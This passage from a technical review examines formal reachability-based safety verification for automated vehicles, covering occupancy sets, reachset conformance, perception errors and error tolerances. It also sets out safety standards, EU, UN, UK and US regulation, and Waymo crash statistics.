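| SanDRA, occupancy sets | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, occupancy sets, with traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

Only the versions with occupancy sets avoided every collision. Adding traffic rules for the ego vehicle, such as the duty to keep a safe distance, made that vehicle brake much more often. Most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the vehicle ahead, so it first had to fall back.

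Verification took 33 ms on average, so it added little to the time the language model took to answer, which was 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds for Qwen3, a smaller model running locally.

SanDRA reaches this speed without leaving out any behaviour of other road users, but its check of an action is weaker than a proof of safety. It computes an outer approximation of the ego vehicle's options. If that set is empty, the action cannot be carried out safely. A non-empty set may still contain no safe option, because it can include manoeuvres the vehicle cannot perform, such as an escape on a road too wet for one. The safety guarantee comes from the verified fail-safe trajectory that the method requires in parallel. The motorway simulator offered no emergency manoeuvres, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its ordinary braking action.

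### Faster sets that lose the guarantee

A neural operator is a network trained to imitate a whole calculation, in this case one step of set propagation. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained one on a million examples from NNV, a conventional verification tool. The network takes the ranges of a car's state variables and control inputs, and outputs the ranges of the state variables one step later. Each step took about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for NNV.

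The network is faster, but its set is no longer guaranteed to contain every position the car can reach. For a single car, it covered 98.6% of the positions in NNV's set after one step but only 95.1% after five, because each step starts from the previous step's slightly wrong result. The network and NNV gave the same verdict on whether the plan was safe in all 200 randomly generated scenarios. From this, the holdout formula gives 95% confidence that their verdicts differ in at most 1.5% of such scenarios. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong verdicts.

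The hundredfold gain also depends on a slow baseline, NNV. Althoff and Dolan's conservative method had already enclosed a complete 7.5-second manoeuvre in 4.2 seconds, less than half the time NNV took for one step.

Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, save time by considering only how far another vehicle can move towards the ego vehicle. They assume that the other vehicle follows a linear model whose coefficients are known only within limits. Their method looks for the combination of coefficients that takes the vehicle furthest towards the ego vehicle and computes a reachable set for that combination only, whereas a full outer approximation has to enclose the motion under every possible combination.

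A query in one direction took 0.154 seconds in MATLAB, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full outer approximation in CORA. The method has to start again for each new direction, so it is faster only for one or two directions. In a simulation with two other vehicles and a new plan every 0.4 seconds, two queries took about 0.31 seconds and fitted into the cycle, whereas two full sets would have taken 0.91 seconds.

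The guarantee is lost here too, because the set does not enclose all possible motions, as Das and Ornik say explicitly. In the five directions they report, it fell short of the full set by up to 4.8%, or about 9 cm for their small simulated vehicle, which the planner's 28 cm safety margin would cover. In other directions the set can be much smaller than the full one, and the planner treats everything outside it as free space. The ego vehicle could therefore steer around the predicted set and into an area that the other vehicle can reach.

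Either method could still help a planner discard bad plans early, as long as a conservative check has the final word.

### Do occupancy sets make cars overcautious?

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that reachable sets raise too many false alarms. Forward sets ignore how drivers react to one another. A driver who sees a car alongside will probably not pull into it, yet the set includes that movement. Backward sets allow the ego vehicle to react, but they assume the other driver is trying to cause a crash.

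One proposed method checks for collisions in two stages. The first uses a backward reachable set for the relative motion of two vehicles, which is calculated in advance and looked up while driving. If the current state is outside this set, no further check is needed. If it is inside, a neural network predicts how the other vehicle will probably accelerate, based on its recent motion and the traffic around it. From this, the method calculates the probability that the two vehicles will overlap at each future moment. The ego vehicle brakes or swerves if the probability exceeds a threshold. When recent predictions have been poor, the method spreads the probabilities over a wider area.

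This removes some false alarms, but it gives up the guarantee in the situations where a crash is possible. Wang and colleagues accept that the prediction can fail in unusual cases. Althoff and Magdici object to probabilistic predictions more generally, because a calculated collision probability of zero does not imply that a collision is impossible.

The main reply to the objection is that the occupancy sets only determine whether the car still has a way out. Its normal driving follows the comfortable plan, which can use the most likely behaviour of other road users, and probabilities are well suited to predicting that. The BMW replay supports this reply, with fewer than one unjustified intervention per 100 checks on its worst trip.

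SanDRA's results are less favourable. Without the added traffic rules, the version with occupancy sets travelled nearly as far as DiLu in the lightest traffic, but 16% less far in one of the two denser settings. Lin and colleagues also measured how often the car complied with a German rule against braking hard without reason. With occupancy sets, it complied in only 14 to 16 of 30 time steps on average, compared with about 20 to 22 when it assumed the most likely behaviour. The objection is therefore partly right for dense traffic, where the vehicle ahead is always close enough that a lawful emergency stop would affect the car.

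### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and industrial use

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, also aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It turns traffic rules into minimum distances to the vehicles ahead and alongside, and specifies how the car must brake when a distance becomes too short. For a car following another in a straight lane, RSS is close to Pek and Althoff's use of braking distance. The approaches differ more in complicated situations, where a set-based verifier checks the entire planned trajectory, at every moment, against everything each road user could do.

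Pek and Althoff argue that RSS assumes others will follow common-sense rules, which real drivers may not do, and that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could verify its trajectories. They developed a competing method, and their first criticism applies to it as well, since its occupancy sets normally contain only lawful behaviour. However, their method can drop a rule for a driver who breaks it. On the second criticism, Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 study that expresses the RSS rules in temporal logic, a formal language that a computer can check.

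BMW's work with Pek and Althoff is a documented industrial use of reachable sets, but in research rather than production. The company supported the driving experiments, and Pek worked in its motion planning group from 2015 to 2019. Pek and Althoff write that authorities must pass regulations on the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers can put the technique into series production. Manufacturers could then have it certified, and if the legal definition of safe driving changed, engineers would only need to update the rules used to compute the occupancy sets.

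## Does the guarantee hold when the model is wrong?

A reachability proof holds only for the traffic model it uses. Suppose a verifier assumes that the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², but the real car can brake at 9 m/s². After two seconds, the model's exact reachable set begins at 24 m, while the real car may be at 22 m. The calculation is correct, but the set omits 2 m of road that the car can reach.

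The model can be wrong in three ways. The equations for the ego vehicle leave out effects such as body roll. Its sensors may misjudge a pedestrian's position or miss the pedestrian entirely. Another driver may do something that the prediction rules out.

### A simple model of a complicated car

In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models* (2012), Althoff and Dolan verified a complicated vehicle model using a simpler one. The complicated model has 28 state variables and uses data for a BMW 320i. It tracks the load, spin and slip of all four wheels, which makes it too complex for set propagation. The simple model has six state variables and merges each pair of wheels into one. Althoff and Dolan computed reachable sets for the simple model, adding disturbances to it until the sets enclosed the motion of the complicated one.

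To find out how much disturbance was needed, they searched for counterexamples with rapidly-exploring random trees. In each time interval, the search repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick a random state near the planned trajectory.
2. Find the state closest to it among those the simulation has already reached.
3. From there, simulate the complicated model under 64 combinations of extreme sensor errors and road friction.
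4. Add the result closest to the random state to the tree.

If any state in the tree lies outside the simple model's reachable set, the engineer enlarges the disturbance and computes the set again.

The tests covered a swerve with braking, a double lane change and a bend, all close to the limits of the tyres. The simple model needed an extra deceleration of up to 1 m/s² because it ignores how tyres slow a car that slides sideways. With the road friction fixed at a middle value, it also needed a disturbance in the direction of travel. This fixed-friction version took 2.97 seconds to enclose the 5.48-second double lane change, while a single simulation of the complicated model took 7.14 seconds.

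Once the search found no more counterexamples, Althoff and Dolan assumed that none existed. To save time, they compared the tree's states with boxes around the reachable sets, so a state could pass the test while lying outside the set itself. The complicated model also leaves out some features of a real car, such as the flexing of the steering system, and the friction values covered only dry roads.

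### Reachset conformance

Measurements of the real vehicle can take the place of the complicated model. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable sets contain everything the real system does, at every time step and for every starting state and sequence of commands. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe this property as both necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety proof from the model to the system. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real car, so in practice engineers require only that the model's sets contain every measurement:

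1. Choose a model, either from physics or by fitting one to data.
2. Add uncertain quantities where the model may be wrong, such as an error in the acceleration or in a sensor reading.
3. Record real runs together with the commands that produced them.
4. Find the smallest uncertainty sets for which the reachable sets contain every measurement.

If the engineer fixes the shapes of the uncertainty sets and leaves only their sizes to be computed, the last step is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

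Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s receives a command to brake at 6 m/s², and a sensor reads its speed every half second. Let α be the largest error in the change of speed per step and γ the largest error in a reading. After k steps, the model's reachable set contains every speed within kα + γ of the predicted speed. The table gives three measured runs in m/s.

| | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 1.5 s |
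|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 17.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Run 1 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| Run 2 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 10.8 |
| Run 3 | 17.1 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Largest deviation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The sets contain all nine readings if α + γ ≥ 0.3, 2α + γ ≥ 0.3 and 3α + γ ≥ 0.5. Their total width is smallest when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, which gives margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m/s. An α of 0.1 m/s per half second means the car's real braking may be anywhere between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s². Attributing all the error to the sensor would require γ = 0.5 and make the first two sets wider than necessary.

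Suppose the measured speed in a fourth run is 10.4 m/s after 1.5 seconds. The lower bound of the model's set at that moment is 10.5 m/s, so the model was not conformant. Including the new run changes both α and γ to 0.15.

Lützow and Althoff found the same weakness in data from EDGAR, a real automated vehicle. They fitted the uncertainty sets to 84 short runs and tested them on 304 others. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements when they knew the vehicle's parameters, such as its wheelbase, and 93.6% when they had to estimate the parameters too.

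Enlarging the uncertainty sets by 20% raised these figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and tripling them covered every measurement. These results come from the same test runs that revealed the misses, so the factor of three would need testing on fresh runs. Tripling the sets would also add a large margin to collision checks. The fitted sets already allowed for errors of up to 2.8 m in one direction in the position readings. A collision check that had to include three times this error would add about 8.5 m, more than the width of two lanes.

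### What a limited number of runs can guarantee

Conformance to recorded runs depends on which runs the engineer happened to record, so the final claim is again partly statistical, even if every later calculation is conservative. In November 2026, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, derived bounds on how well such a model covers new runs. If the linear program adjusts p sizes to fit N runs, the probability that the model covers a new run is, on average over possible data sets, at least

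1 − p/(N + 1).

In the braking example, runs 1 and 3 alone determine α and γ, so removing run 2 would not change them. A new run can fall outside the sets only if it would be one of the runs that determine the sizes. At most p of the N + 1 runs do so, and each run is equally likely to be one of them, so the new run falls outside with probability at most p/(N + 1). With two sizes and three runs, the guaranteed coverage is only 50%, and raising it to 99% takes 199 runs.

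The scenario condition described earlier gives a coverage bound for the particular model in use. In a pendulum example with five sizes, 500 runs are enough to establish, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

The experiments agreed with the theory. In 2,400 repetitions with the pendulum, coverage fell below a bound that should hold with 99% confidence five times, while the theory allows about 24. On recordings from an industrial robot, a model with seven sizes fitted to 200 runs covered about 98% of new runs, compared with the guaranteed average of 96.5%.

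The linear program uses a linearized version of the model, so the method adds further uncertainty to cover the linearization error. Without this addition, a quadrotor model reproduced only about 95% of the runs used to fit it.

The guarantee covers measured values, which may differ from the true ones. Like the statistical guarantees described earlier, it also requires independent runs under the same conditions in which the model will later be used, so a car model fitted to data from dry roads has no guarantee on snow.

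*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) criticizes reachset conformance because it cannot guarantee that the sets contain unseen measurements. The paper's alternative, which was also tried on data from an autonomous car, gives this guarantee but needs a known bound on the noise, like the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier. If the engineer has to estimate that bound from data, the sets are again not guaranteed to contain unseen measurements.

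### Combining models of components

Carmakers often test components separately, long before they have a complete car. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, November 2026) proves that conformant component models form a conformant model of the whole system. The components may be connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. In a series, for example, the first model's set contains the first component's true output. The second model takes that whole set as its input, so its own set contains the second component's true output.

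The statistical guarantees combine too. The whole model can miss a run only if at least one component model does, so its probability of a miss is at most the sum of theirs. If every component model uses N runs, the bound is again 1 − p/(N + 1), where p is now the total number of adjustable sizes in all the models.

They applied the method to a car brake on a test bench. In eight runs, the brake slowed a simulated vehicle from 100 km/h at different temperatures, with a dry, wet or corroded disc. A model fitted to six of the runs enclosed the other two. This is weak evidence because, with six sizes and six runs, the formula guarantees average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. They also combined a neural network model of the hydraulic unit with a separate friction model, and fitted the combination's 21 sizes to eight runs. The bound is then below zero, so it guarantees nothing. They acknowledge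 that useful guarantees would take many more runs and more varied braking commands, since all eight runs used the same one.

The brake study also shows how to update a model after a design change. When the engineers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. They recorded a ninth run and solved a new linear program, which required the updated model to enclose that run and the uncertainty sets to keep at least 99% of their old size. Before the changed system has been measured, an engineer can enlarge the sets by judgement, but this gives no statistical guarantee.

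### Errors in perception

A conformant model of the car's motion doesn't help if the car is wrong about what is around it, so the verifier also needs a bound on the perception error. Geng and colleagues estimate this bound from recorded data, so their guarantee is only statistical. A bound that holds in every situation may require strong assumptions. Physical models of lidar miss effects such as reflected rays, and a learned simulator of the sensor may not match the real world.

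A verifier can account for uncertainty in a car's position by enlarging its occupancy set, but it cannot do this for a car that the system has never detected. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models misdetection and measurement noise separately for a car with adaptive cruise control. It represents misdetection by a Markov chain, which switches between conditions at random, and measurement noise by a Wiener process, a random walk in continuous time. Such a walk can drift any distance, so no bounded set contains all its possible values, and a safety claim based on this model has to be probabilistic.

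A conservative check can allow for a misdetection if there is a limit on how long it lasts. In the earlier car-following example, both cars drive at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle needs a gap of 6 m because it takes 0.3 seconds to react. If its detector can lose the car ahead for half a second just as that car brakes, the reaction takes 0.8 seconds and the required gap grows to 16 m.

### Drivers who leave their predicted sets

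With the rule-based occupancy sets described earlier, the verifier can drop a rule for a driver only after detecting a violation. By then, the ego vehicle's fail-safe trajectory may no longer be safe, because the verifier checked it against a set that the driver has already left.

Some researchers replace fixed assumptions with bounds learned from each driver's recent behaviour. In *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate another vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path from its measured position and speed. A linear program then finds a small zonotope containing the last five estimates. This is much the same calculation as in reachset conformance, but with only five data points, usually from a single manoeuvre. The method adds a small margin to this set of inputs and propagates it through a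 vehicle model to predict where the vehicle could be over the next two seconds.

In a test on one simulated vehicle driving through a street grid, the method predicted ten occupancy sets at each of 150 moments, one for every 0.2 seconds ahead. Of the 1,500 sets, 89.13% contained the vehicle's actual position.

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Correct sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 100% |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 96.67% |
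| 5 | 1.0 s | 90.67% |
| 7 | 1.4 s | 85.33% |
| 10 | 2.0 s | 76.67% |

Most misses occurred when the vehicle changed manoeuvre, for example from a turn to a straight. The propagation step is designed to enclose every motion that the learned inputs allow, but the vehicle's actual input lay outside the learned set 10% of the time. A set-based method is conservative only if its input bounds are also conservative. For example, if the driver of the car ahead has recently accelerated or braked at no more than 1 m/s², bounds learned from that behaviour might imply that the car will travel 38 to 42 m in the next two seconds, but under full braking it would travel only 24 m.

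Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues argue that the misses are not critical because the method makes a new prediction every 0.2 seconds. This helps only if the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision when the new prediction arrives. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so it needs predictions more than two seconds ahead. At two seconds, almost a quarter of the sets were wrong. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues also tried a fixed set of inputs covering everything the vehicle did in the simulation, but they considered the resulting occupancy sets too large for planning.

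*FloCOS* (Dong, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the occupancy set directly, without a model of the other vehicle's motion. For each moment up to two seconds ahead, the network outputs eight convex shapes, whose union can leave free space between two possible routes. Training penalizes both missed positions and unnecessary area. In tests on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the sets were compact and had high coverage, and the ego vehicle completed more interactions than it did with the competing methods. But each recording contains only one future, so a set that contains what the other driver did can score full coverage even if it leaves out an emergency stop that the driver could have made.

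## How much error can a safety-critical vehicle tolerate?

An occupancy set that is too small can cause verification to miss a possible crash, which is much more serious than the false alarms caused by a set that is too large by the same amount.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend, and the nearest hidden spot where a pedestrian could be standing is 31 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop in time from 20 m/s. The table shows what happens if the verifier places that spot too near, which makes the set too large, or too far, which makes it too small. The impact speeds assume that a pedestrian is standing there.

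| Error | Set too large: loss of speed | Set too small: speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.1 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 1 m | 1.3 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 2 m | 2.6 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 5 m | 6.7 km/h | 32 km/h |

The impact speed is √(2ae), where a is the braking limit and e is the missing distance. Because of the square root, even small omissions matter. Leaving out 10 cm gives about a third of the impact speed that leaving out a metre does.

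### How much of a gap the error uses up

In the earlier car-following example, both cars drive at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle needs a gap of 6 m. A one-second gap is 20 m, which leaves 14 m to spare. The ego vehicle can still follow at one second if the verifier overestimates the reachable set of the car ahead, unless this adds more than 14 m to the required gap. If the verifier assumes that the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² when its real limit is 8 m/s², the required gap grows by 5 m. The tripled uncertainty sets for EDGAR would add about 8.5 m, or 60% of the spare distance.

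Suppose the car ahead can brake at 9 m/s² but the verifier assumes 8 m/s². An ego vehicle that keeps only the 6 m gap will hit the car ahead at a relative speed of about 15 km/h. With a 20 m gap there is no collision, because the true requirement is 8.8 m. A car that usually keeps large gaps can therefore drive for a long time with a faulty braking limit before anyone notices.

Cars have much less room sideways. Two cars 1.8 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, pass each other 1.7 m apart. If the two cars' reachable sets together contain more than 1.7 m of sideways excess, the verifier will reject every attempt to pass. A tolerance for set error therefore has to specify a direction.

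### When caution causes harm

A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the car brake hard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, assumes in its rules for junctions that other drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle makes a needless emergency stop from 20 m/s, a driver 20 m behind with the same brakes and that reaction time will hit it at a relative speed of 43 km/h. By contrast, the longest unjustified intervention in the BMW replay, braking at about 2 m/s² for 1.75 seconds, would shorten the gap by only about 5 m. In the regulation's test for such false alarms, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

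Stopping can also cause problems for others. Smart Cities Dive reported that some driverless Waymo taxis stopped and blocked traffic during a San Francisco blackout that knocked out traffic signals. A verifier that treats every standstill as safe would not count this as a failure.

Too much caution can lead to a crash that the car could have avoided. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that wrongly concludes that a collision is unavoidable and prepares for the impact instead of swerving. An inner approximation of the car's escape manoeuvres can cause this mistake because it leaves out some manoeuvres that would work. If the verifier finds no guaranteed escape, the car should still try the most promising manoeuvre.

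### How long a check may take

A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second. It covers 84 m during the 4.2 seconds that verification took at Carnegie Mellon, but 0.7 m during the 36 ms that prediction and planning took on average in the BMW replay.

A slow check normally reduces comfort but not safety, because the car still has its previously verified plan. The delay becomes dangerous when something happens that the previous sets did not cover.

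The European regulation sets a time limit for one such case, in which another vehicle cuts in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the speed difference, β = 6 m/s² is the car's braking deceleration, ρ = 0.1 s is the delay before braking starts, and τ = 0.3 s is the time the brakes then take to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. If the car needed 0.5 seconds to start braking, it would have 6.7 m too little room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at about 32 km/h. The 0.1 seconds must also cover detection, so a 36 ms check would leave 64 ms for everything else.

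### From checks to hours

At ten checks a second, a vehicle makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even a small violation probability can allow many escapes. The lowest bound in the comparison of holdout and wait-and-judge tests was 0.018, which would allow up to 648 escapes an hour.

Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁸ undetected escapes an hour, or one in 100 million hours. The chance of at least one escape in an hour is no more than the sum of the chances for the individual checks, a rule known as the union bound. Each check may therefore have a violation probability of at most

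10⁻⁸ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

Showing this requires about 7.5 × 10¹³ samples with no escapes, by the zero-violation formula with β = 10⁻⁹. Running them at a thousand simulations a second would take about 2,400 years.

This overstates the need, partly because successive checks are correlated. If a driver brakes harder than the model allows, the same manoeuvre may violate all 20 sets that the verifier computes over two seconds, and the union bound counts it 20 times. If escapes always came in runs of 20, a twentieth of the samples would be enough, which would reduce the computing time. But each sample would then represent two seconds of driving instead of a tenth of a second, so the samples would still have to represent 2.1 billion hours of traffic in total.

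The second reason is that most escapes do not cause crashes. The other vehicle may leave its set on the side facing away from the ego vehicle, or the gap may still be large enough to avoid a collision. If one escape in 1,000 led to a crash, a target of 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour would allow 10⁻⁵ escapes an hour. Together with runs of 20, this would reduce the requirement to about 3.7 billion samples, or 43 days of simulation.

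An engineer who wants to use the smaller figure has to justify both reductions. The engineer can measure how long escapes last from recordings of whole drives. To show with 95% confidence that at most one escape in 1,000 causes a crash, the engineer needs about 3,000 escapes without a crash, or about 21,000 for β = 10⁻⁹. Escapes are too rare in ordinary simulations to collect that many, so the engineer would need importance sampling, with weights that reflect real traffic.

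Conservative methods have no violation probability of their own, but their assumptions can fail. At ten readings a second, sensor noise would exceed Althoff and Dolan's limit of three standard deviations about 97 times an hour for each measured quantity. If the noise followed a normal distribution exactly, reducing this rate to 10⁻⁸ an hour would require a limit of about 7.3 standard deviations, which would increase their 8 cm allowance for position errors to almost 20 cm. The added excess is small, but no practical set of recordings could show that the noise stays normal so far from the mean.

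The evidence about other drivers is also limited. None of the 1,074 vehicles recorded on US Highway 101 left its predicted set. If they were a random sample, this would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of such vehicles leave their sets. An ego vehicle that meets 100 others an hour could still, every three or four hours, meet one that leaves its set.

### What the technical standards cover

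The figure of 10⁻⁸ an hour appears in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It is the target for random hardware failures that could violate a safety goal at the strictest of the standard's four safety levels. The target covers a failing memory chip but not a prediction that underestimates another driver's braking, which can happen when every component works as designed. Engineers can choose to apply the figure to errors in reachable sets, but the standard does not require it.

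Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault. ISO 21448 sets no universal failure rate. Manufacturers have to choose and justify acceptance criteria.

| Standard | What it covers | Role of formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Recommended for software units at the two strictest levels |
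| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as a missed pedestrian | Not required |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about how other road users may move | Not required, but the assumptions can be used in a proof |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Not required, but a proof can serve as evidence |
| DO-333 | Formal methods for aviation software | Can replace some tests |

IEEE 2846 is the standard most closely related to occupancy sets. It lists the kinds of limits that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, but does not set their values. One manufacturer could assume maximum braking of 6 m/s² and another 9 m/s², and both would comply.

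UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe. A reachability proof would fit into such an argument, along with the reasons for believing the proof's assumptions.

Aviation standards give formal proofs more explicit credit. DO-333 supplements DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and lets a developer use formal analysis instead of some tests. The developer must show that the method never declares a property true when it may be false, justify every assumption, and still run some tests on the actual computer. A similar rule for cars could give credit for proving that the verifier's program computes an outer approximation, but it would not help establish how hard the car ahead can brake.

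### What governments require

None of the main rules for automated driving requires a formal proof for approval. The European regulation gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but only as an indication. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

Some of the regulation's requirements nevertheless resemble the properties that reachability analysis proves. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at full force, unless another vehicle has cut in. This requirement covers every way of braking, but the track test for it only requires the vehicle ahead to brake at 6 m/s² or more. In the car-following example, an ego vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² could pass a test at exactly 6 m/s² with a gap of little more than 1 m, but it would need 6 m if the vehicle ahead also braked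 at 8 m/s².

A proof could cover all cases between and beyond the tests. The regulation allows manufacturers to use mathematical models to support their safety concept, especially for situations that are hard to test, but simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. Its list of suitable safety analyses includes fault trees and similar methods, but not formal verification.

The regulation also limits what the car has to be prepared for. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. Someone running at 10 km/h covers 2.8 m in a second instead of 1.4 m, so an occupancy set based on the regulation's 5 km/h would be too small for a runner.

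An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), is stricter for automated valet parking. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid colliding with anything in its path. Taken literally, this forces the car to drive very slowly past spaces it cannot see into. With the braking values from the cut-in rule, the car would have to drive at 13 km/h or less if a person could step out 2 m ahead.

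In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the binding version for many countries, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

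The UN rules rely mainly on a safety case rather than a single performance figure, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules' general standard is a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer could therefore offer a reachability proof as evidence, but it would still have to persuade the authority that the proof's assumptions hold.

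Britain plans to use nearly the same standard. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes to judge cars by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It considers zero collisions unrealistic. The consultation also reports a warning that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars that seem too cautious, which would be another drawback of excessive caution. The final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

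The United States has no comparable approval process, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, as Techdirt notes. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require them to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft did not require manufacturers to submit the safety case routinely. The bill was still before Congress in June 2026, when Holland & Knight (2026) called it the leading bill on autonomous vehicles. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on new requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road.

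### Proofs and crash statistics

Crash statistics measure the safety of the whole vehicle in real traffic. Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives approximate numbers of crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
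|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Any injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes. Needless braking could be one reason, but these totals combine crashes in which the taxi was hit from behind with those in which it hit the vehicle ahead.

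The human figures for injury crashes are corrected upward for the roughly 32% of such crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. The human comparison figures leave out freeways. They also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they describe an average driver rather than a careful one.

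An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, as Benzinga reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Only Waymo can be compared with human drivers in this way, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

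Even 271.3 million miles of driving is not enough to measure very rare events. At an average of 20 mph, that distance takes about 13.6 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time is a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and with so few crashes the true rate could be three times as high. Confirming the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours, or 600 million miles, without a death. Confirming a rate of 10⁻⁸ would take 6 billion miles.

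Software updates make this harder. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a serious crash once in 100 million miles. If the fleet drives 10 million miles before the next update, the fault has only about a 10% chance of causing a crash in that time. Zhao and colleagues expect formal methods to reduce the work of checking updates, since often only a small part of the proof has to change. They also rate the models used in formal methods as less realistic than simulation or road tests.

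A proof for a single manoeuvre can cover an emergency stop that no fleet has recorded, as long as the stop lies within the assumed limits. But it cannot show how often those limits fail, and it covers only the causes of a crash that the model includes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* examined 45 serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. A check of the planned trajectory would not have covered this failure, because it would have assumed that the wheel stays on.

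Fleet data can therefore help most by testing a proof's assumptions, which may fail much more often than cars crash. If drivers exceeded an assumed braking limit once in 10,000 hours, 13.6 million hours of driving would contain about 1,360 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. The European regulation already requires manufacturers that depart from its standard test parameters to support their own assumptions with data from vehicles in service.
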